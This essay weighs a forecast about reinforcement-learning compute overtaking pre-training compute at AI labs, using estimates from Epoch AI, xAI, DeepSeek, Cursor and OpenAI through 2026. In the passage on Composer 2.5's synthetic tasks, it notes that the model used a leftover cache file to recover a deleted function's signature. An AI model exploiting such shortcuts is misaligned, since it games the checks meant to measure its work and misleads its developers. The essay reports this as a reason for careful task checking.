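Ho and Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute ordinary models would have needed to match reasoning models, using a curve of benchmark scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times more to match o1. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ran from 1 to 100 times, with about 10 in the middle. The reasoning models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on, so most of this gain came from a new method rather than from more compute.

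Ho and Berg also used Anthropic's Claude models to separate the effect of the training from that of longer reasoning, and found a roughly even split. That gives training a larger role than Ord does. But the newer Claude model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended reasoning switched off, so some of the half credited to training may be due to longer output. Ho and Berg called their estimates highly uncertain, and expected the returns to reasoning to stay high for at least another year.

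Their figure is for the arrival of reasoning models, but Josh You's third claim rests on the next step, from o1 to o3, and nobody has separated the effect of compute from the effect of ideas in that step. Greenblatt thought it was hard even to define the question, because using ten times more RL compute probably meant building many new training tasks, and it isn't obvious whether that work counts as compute, data or algorithms.

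Greenblatt believed that better algorithms had contributed more to progress than added compute over the previous two years as a whole. He guessed that they had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 4.5 each year. With actual compute growing 3.5-fold a year, effective compute grew nearly 16-fold a year. Neither trend depends on RL taking a rising share of the budget.

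## How the forecast compares with events through 2026

### How large RL runs became

On 9 July 2025, two months after Josh You's forecast, xAI released Grok 4, whose RL run may have been as large as any earlier training run. xAI wrote in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used Colossus, its 200,000-chip data centre, to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of earlier RL. The largest run in Epoch AI's list of large training runs is xAI's previous model, Grok-3, at 4.6e26 FLOP. If the RL for Grok 4 matched that, reasoning training reached the frontier in July 2025, sooner than any of the convergence dates calculated earlier.

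A literal match in FLOP is hard to fit into the calendar, though. In its cost estimates for two Chinese developers, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach only 5% to 20% of their top speed during RL, against 15% to 35% in pre-training, because RL involves so much generating of answers. At 20%, 200,000 H100 chips would need:

4.6e26 / (200,000 × 1e15 × 0.2) ≈ 1.15e7 seconds, or 133 days

That is most of the five months between the two models, and at 5% the run would take nearly a year and a half. Using 8-bit arithmetic to generate answers would shorten the run, but xAI more likely meant that RL took about as many chips, or as much chip time, as pre-training. Chip time matters because companies run out of it, and by that measure xAI may well have reached convergence in July 2025, though Grok 4's RL probably used a few times fewer FLOP than its pre-training.

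DeepSeek remained much further from the frontier. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports an RL budget of more than 10% of the model's pre-training budget. If pre-training took the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, 10% would be 266,000 chip-hours, compared with 147,000 for everything that went into R1. The 10% figure is only a lower limit, but at the o1-to-o3 pace, RL would have grown to more than ten times pre-training by late 2025, and DeepSeek would not have described that as "more than 10%".

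Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, went further in relative terms. It released Composer 1.5 on 9 February 2026, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026). Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement, reports that the company scaled RL 20 times further on the same pre-trained model it had used for Composer 1. Digital Applied adds that post-training (all training after pre-training) used more compute than pre-training the base model. So RL can overtake pre-training within a single model, but this isn't convergence in You's sense, because the base model may be small. An RL stage as large as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would still be under 1% of Grok-3's compute.

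The forecast was mainly about OpenAI, for which there is less evidence. Epoch AI's list has no compute figure for o1 or o3. To estimate OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training for the o-series used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base models. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, about four months after o3. Another tenfold increase would put its RL compute at 10% to 300% of its pre-training compute, a range too wide to show which stage used more.

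GPT-5's total training compute gives a better limit on its RL compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. If so, GPT-5's RL stage also used less compute than GPT-4.5's whole training run. OpenAI had therefore probably not scaled RL to the frontier of training compute by August 2025, even if xAI had.

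Developers may also have good reason to stop scaling up RL well before it takes up the whole budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a law that predicts a model's performance from its size, pre-training tokens and RL compute. The researchers used it to find the best split between pre-training and RL for each total budget. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million, though the trend may not hold for frontier models, which are much larger. If RL's fast growth ends at 28% of the largest runs' compute instead of 100%, the central date for convergence moves from April to January 2026.

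### Whether the growth of RL has slowed

Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's smaller total training compute to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training. Before reasoning models, most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. In Epoch AI's example of the roughly tenfold gain from the new post-training methods, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

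OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or kept training a smaller model until it had used as much compute. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, while Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, likewise report that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. On this account, OpenAI's RL was running into other limits before it reached the compute frontier, so any slowdown at that point would not be evidence for You's explanation.

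Epoch AI still expected the frontier to limit growth, and thought the current rate probably couldn't last "much more than a year". Counting from September 2025, that means growth would reach the limit in late 2026 or later, at least several months after You's "perhaps within a year". The post uses the same estimate of tenfold growth every four months as You's forecast, and You gave feedback on it, so it is not an independent check.

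By December 2026, growth at that pace had almost certainly ended, because OpenAI did not have enough chips for it. Twenty months had passed since o3, enough for five tenfold increases, or a factor of 100,000. Suppose o3's RL took only 1.3e24 FLOP, ten times the figure that DeepSeek's chip-hours imply for R1-Zero. The same pace would then require 1.3e29 FLOP. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), You estimated that OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If that quadrupled during 2026, and OpenAI then ran every chip for a full year at 30% of top speed, it would get:

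6.8 million × 1e15 × 0.3 × 3.15e7 seconds ≈ 6.4e28 FLOP

This is half of what the RL run alone would need.

It is much harder to tell when growth in RL compute slowed, or to what rate. Working that out would require RL figures for several successive models from one leading developer, but the disclosures so far are scattered ratios from different companies. Josh You wrote in May 2026 that data on total training compute for closed frontier models was also limited after early 2025. The available figures can't show whether RL compute now grows fourfold a year, as he predicted.

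Cursor's later plans do fit the mechanism he described. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, Cursor wrote that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, using ten times more total compute. Once RL uses more compute than pre-training, as it did in Composer 1.5, a developer can't scale RL much further without raising total compute.

A shortage of problems, one of You's main worries, doesn't seem to have stopped Cursor. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and made or selected harder ones during training as the model began to solve most of them. In one type of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working codebase, the model has to rebuild it, and the existing tests score the result. Tasks made this way need careful checking. In one case the model used a leftover cache file to work out a deleted function's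 signature. xAI had also extended its checkable training data for Grok 4 from mostly maths and code to many more domains.

In September 2025, Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected OpenAI to learn how to scale post-training productively and to bring many more chips online. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly described the lack of larger runs as a pause, caused partly by a shortage of chips. It cited You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied 200,000 H100s for about 193 days at 30% of top speed, leaving far fewer GPUs for research and customers. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but that alone doesn't confirm the prediction, because a new generation need not use more compute than the last, as GPT-5 showed.

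### Whether the frontier still grows fourfold a year

Josh You's predicted growth rate for RL after convergence depends on frontier training compute growing about fourfold a year. Later data cover the money and chips available for training better than the training itself. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports growth in spending as of November 2026. Epoch AI also tracks the computing power of newly sold chips and the record capacity of a single data centre, which has doubled every seven months. The table compares these figures with the earlier trend in training compute and You's capacity estimates from May 2026.

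| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest runs | 4–5× | up to early 2025 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about 4× | end of 2023 to end of 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | up to late 2026 |
| Capacity of the largest data centre | about 3.3× | since August 2024 |
| World stock of AI computing power | about 3× | 2025 |
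| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | about 2.5× | since 2024 |

Only the first row measures training FLOP. Computing capacity can grow faster than spending because AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so three times the money could buy nearly four times the computing power. But in 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%, which would cancel that gain for a company that rents at market prices. Not all capacity goes to training, either. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, compared with $5 billion on research and training, and serving more customers leaves fewer chips for training.

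With those reservations, fourfold a year still looks like a fair estimate of how fast the leading companies' training compute is growing. There is no sign in the figures that this growth sped up enough for RL compute to keep growing tenfold every few months.

A problem with the forecast here is that leading companies had not been using their new capacity for proportionally larger training runs. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. Such a company can increase training compute much more than fourfold for its next model by giving one run a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI thought that growth in training compute could "come back with a vengeance" for this reason. RL compute could therefore keep growing faster than fourfold a year for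 some time after it overtook pre-training, until training runs had caught up with the supply of chips.

In the longer run, fourfold annual growth may be too high. In May 2026, Josh You made the same kind of argument about the whole industry that he had made about RL a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and their compute was growing faster than the world total. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world total. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. He thought this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

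If frontier training compute grew threefold a year instead of fourfold, RL compute would catch up with it only about two weeks sooner. But over the following two years, RL compute would grow 9-fold instead of 16-fold.

### How much compute goes into research

Epoch AI has since measured the research overhead that the forecast left out by comparing the cost of final training runs with all spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies. Final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The two Chinese companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the stock market. Epoch AI estimated the FLOP used to train their released models and converted it into dollars, using a range of chip speeds and rental prices. Without a family of video models, MiniMax's share drops to about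 12%.

The remaining money went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

Research overhead is clearly large, but the figures don't separate RL from pre-training, so they can't show whether RL needs more experimentation. They also cover only one period per company, so they can't show whether overhead is shrinking as Josh You expected. GPT-5 provides better evidence on both points. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than the previous flagship. If Epoch AI is right that a shortage of compute for experiments helped keep that run small, then overhead held back the scaling of RL.

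If final runs take about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D budget, the company could make them several times larger without buying any chips by diverting compute from experiments. At the o1-to-o3 pace, diverting all of that compute would allow only about four more months of growth.

### Whether progress slowed

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for changes in the speed of progress on four measures. The first was Epoch AI's own capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. The second was the time horizon calculated by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The researchers used the logarithm of the time horizon so that steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. They also built an index from several mathematics benchmarks and another from WeirdML, a set of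 unusual machine-learning tasks.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted each curve to only the earlier data and used it to predict later results, then added another observation, refitted the curve and repeated the test. They compared the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

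Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times faster. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not focused their RL on such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist mostly of maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

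These results support the premise of You's third claim, since progress was unusually fast while RL compute was growing quickly. They don't show that compute was the cause, because longer reasoning and new training methods arrived in the same months. They also don't test the predicted slowdown very well. The study came out in the same month as the forecast's central date for convergence. Most of its curves could bend only upwards, and the one that allowed a change of direction had a single break, so it couldn't capture both a speed-up in 2024 and a later slowdown.

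The study does help estimate how large a slowdown to look for. Suppose all the extra speed of reasoning models came from the growth of RL compute, and this contribution fell to a fifth after convergence, as log-linear returns imply. Progress would then slow by roughly half, from two or three times the pace before reasoning models to about 1.2 to 1.4 times that pace.

Newer results show no clear sign of such a drop. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The increase partly reflects how quickly mathematicians adopted the tools, so it doesn't directly measure capability. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, worked on real tasks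 from Epoch AI's staff. Those two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but none of the six met its standard for employees. That suggests the index overstates how useful the models are for such work, but a single test can't show whether they are improving more slowly.

Josh You could be right about compute even if progress has not slowed. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding. Better methods can also produce better results with less compute within RL. Cursor's model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens during one task and get a single score at the end, which does little to show which step went wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after the model had called one that didn't exist. It then trained the model to behave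 the same way without the hint. The model learns more from each attempt this way, so it can keep improving quickly while RL compute grows more slowly.
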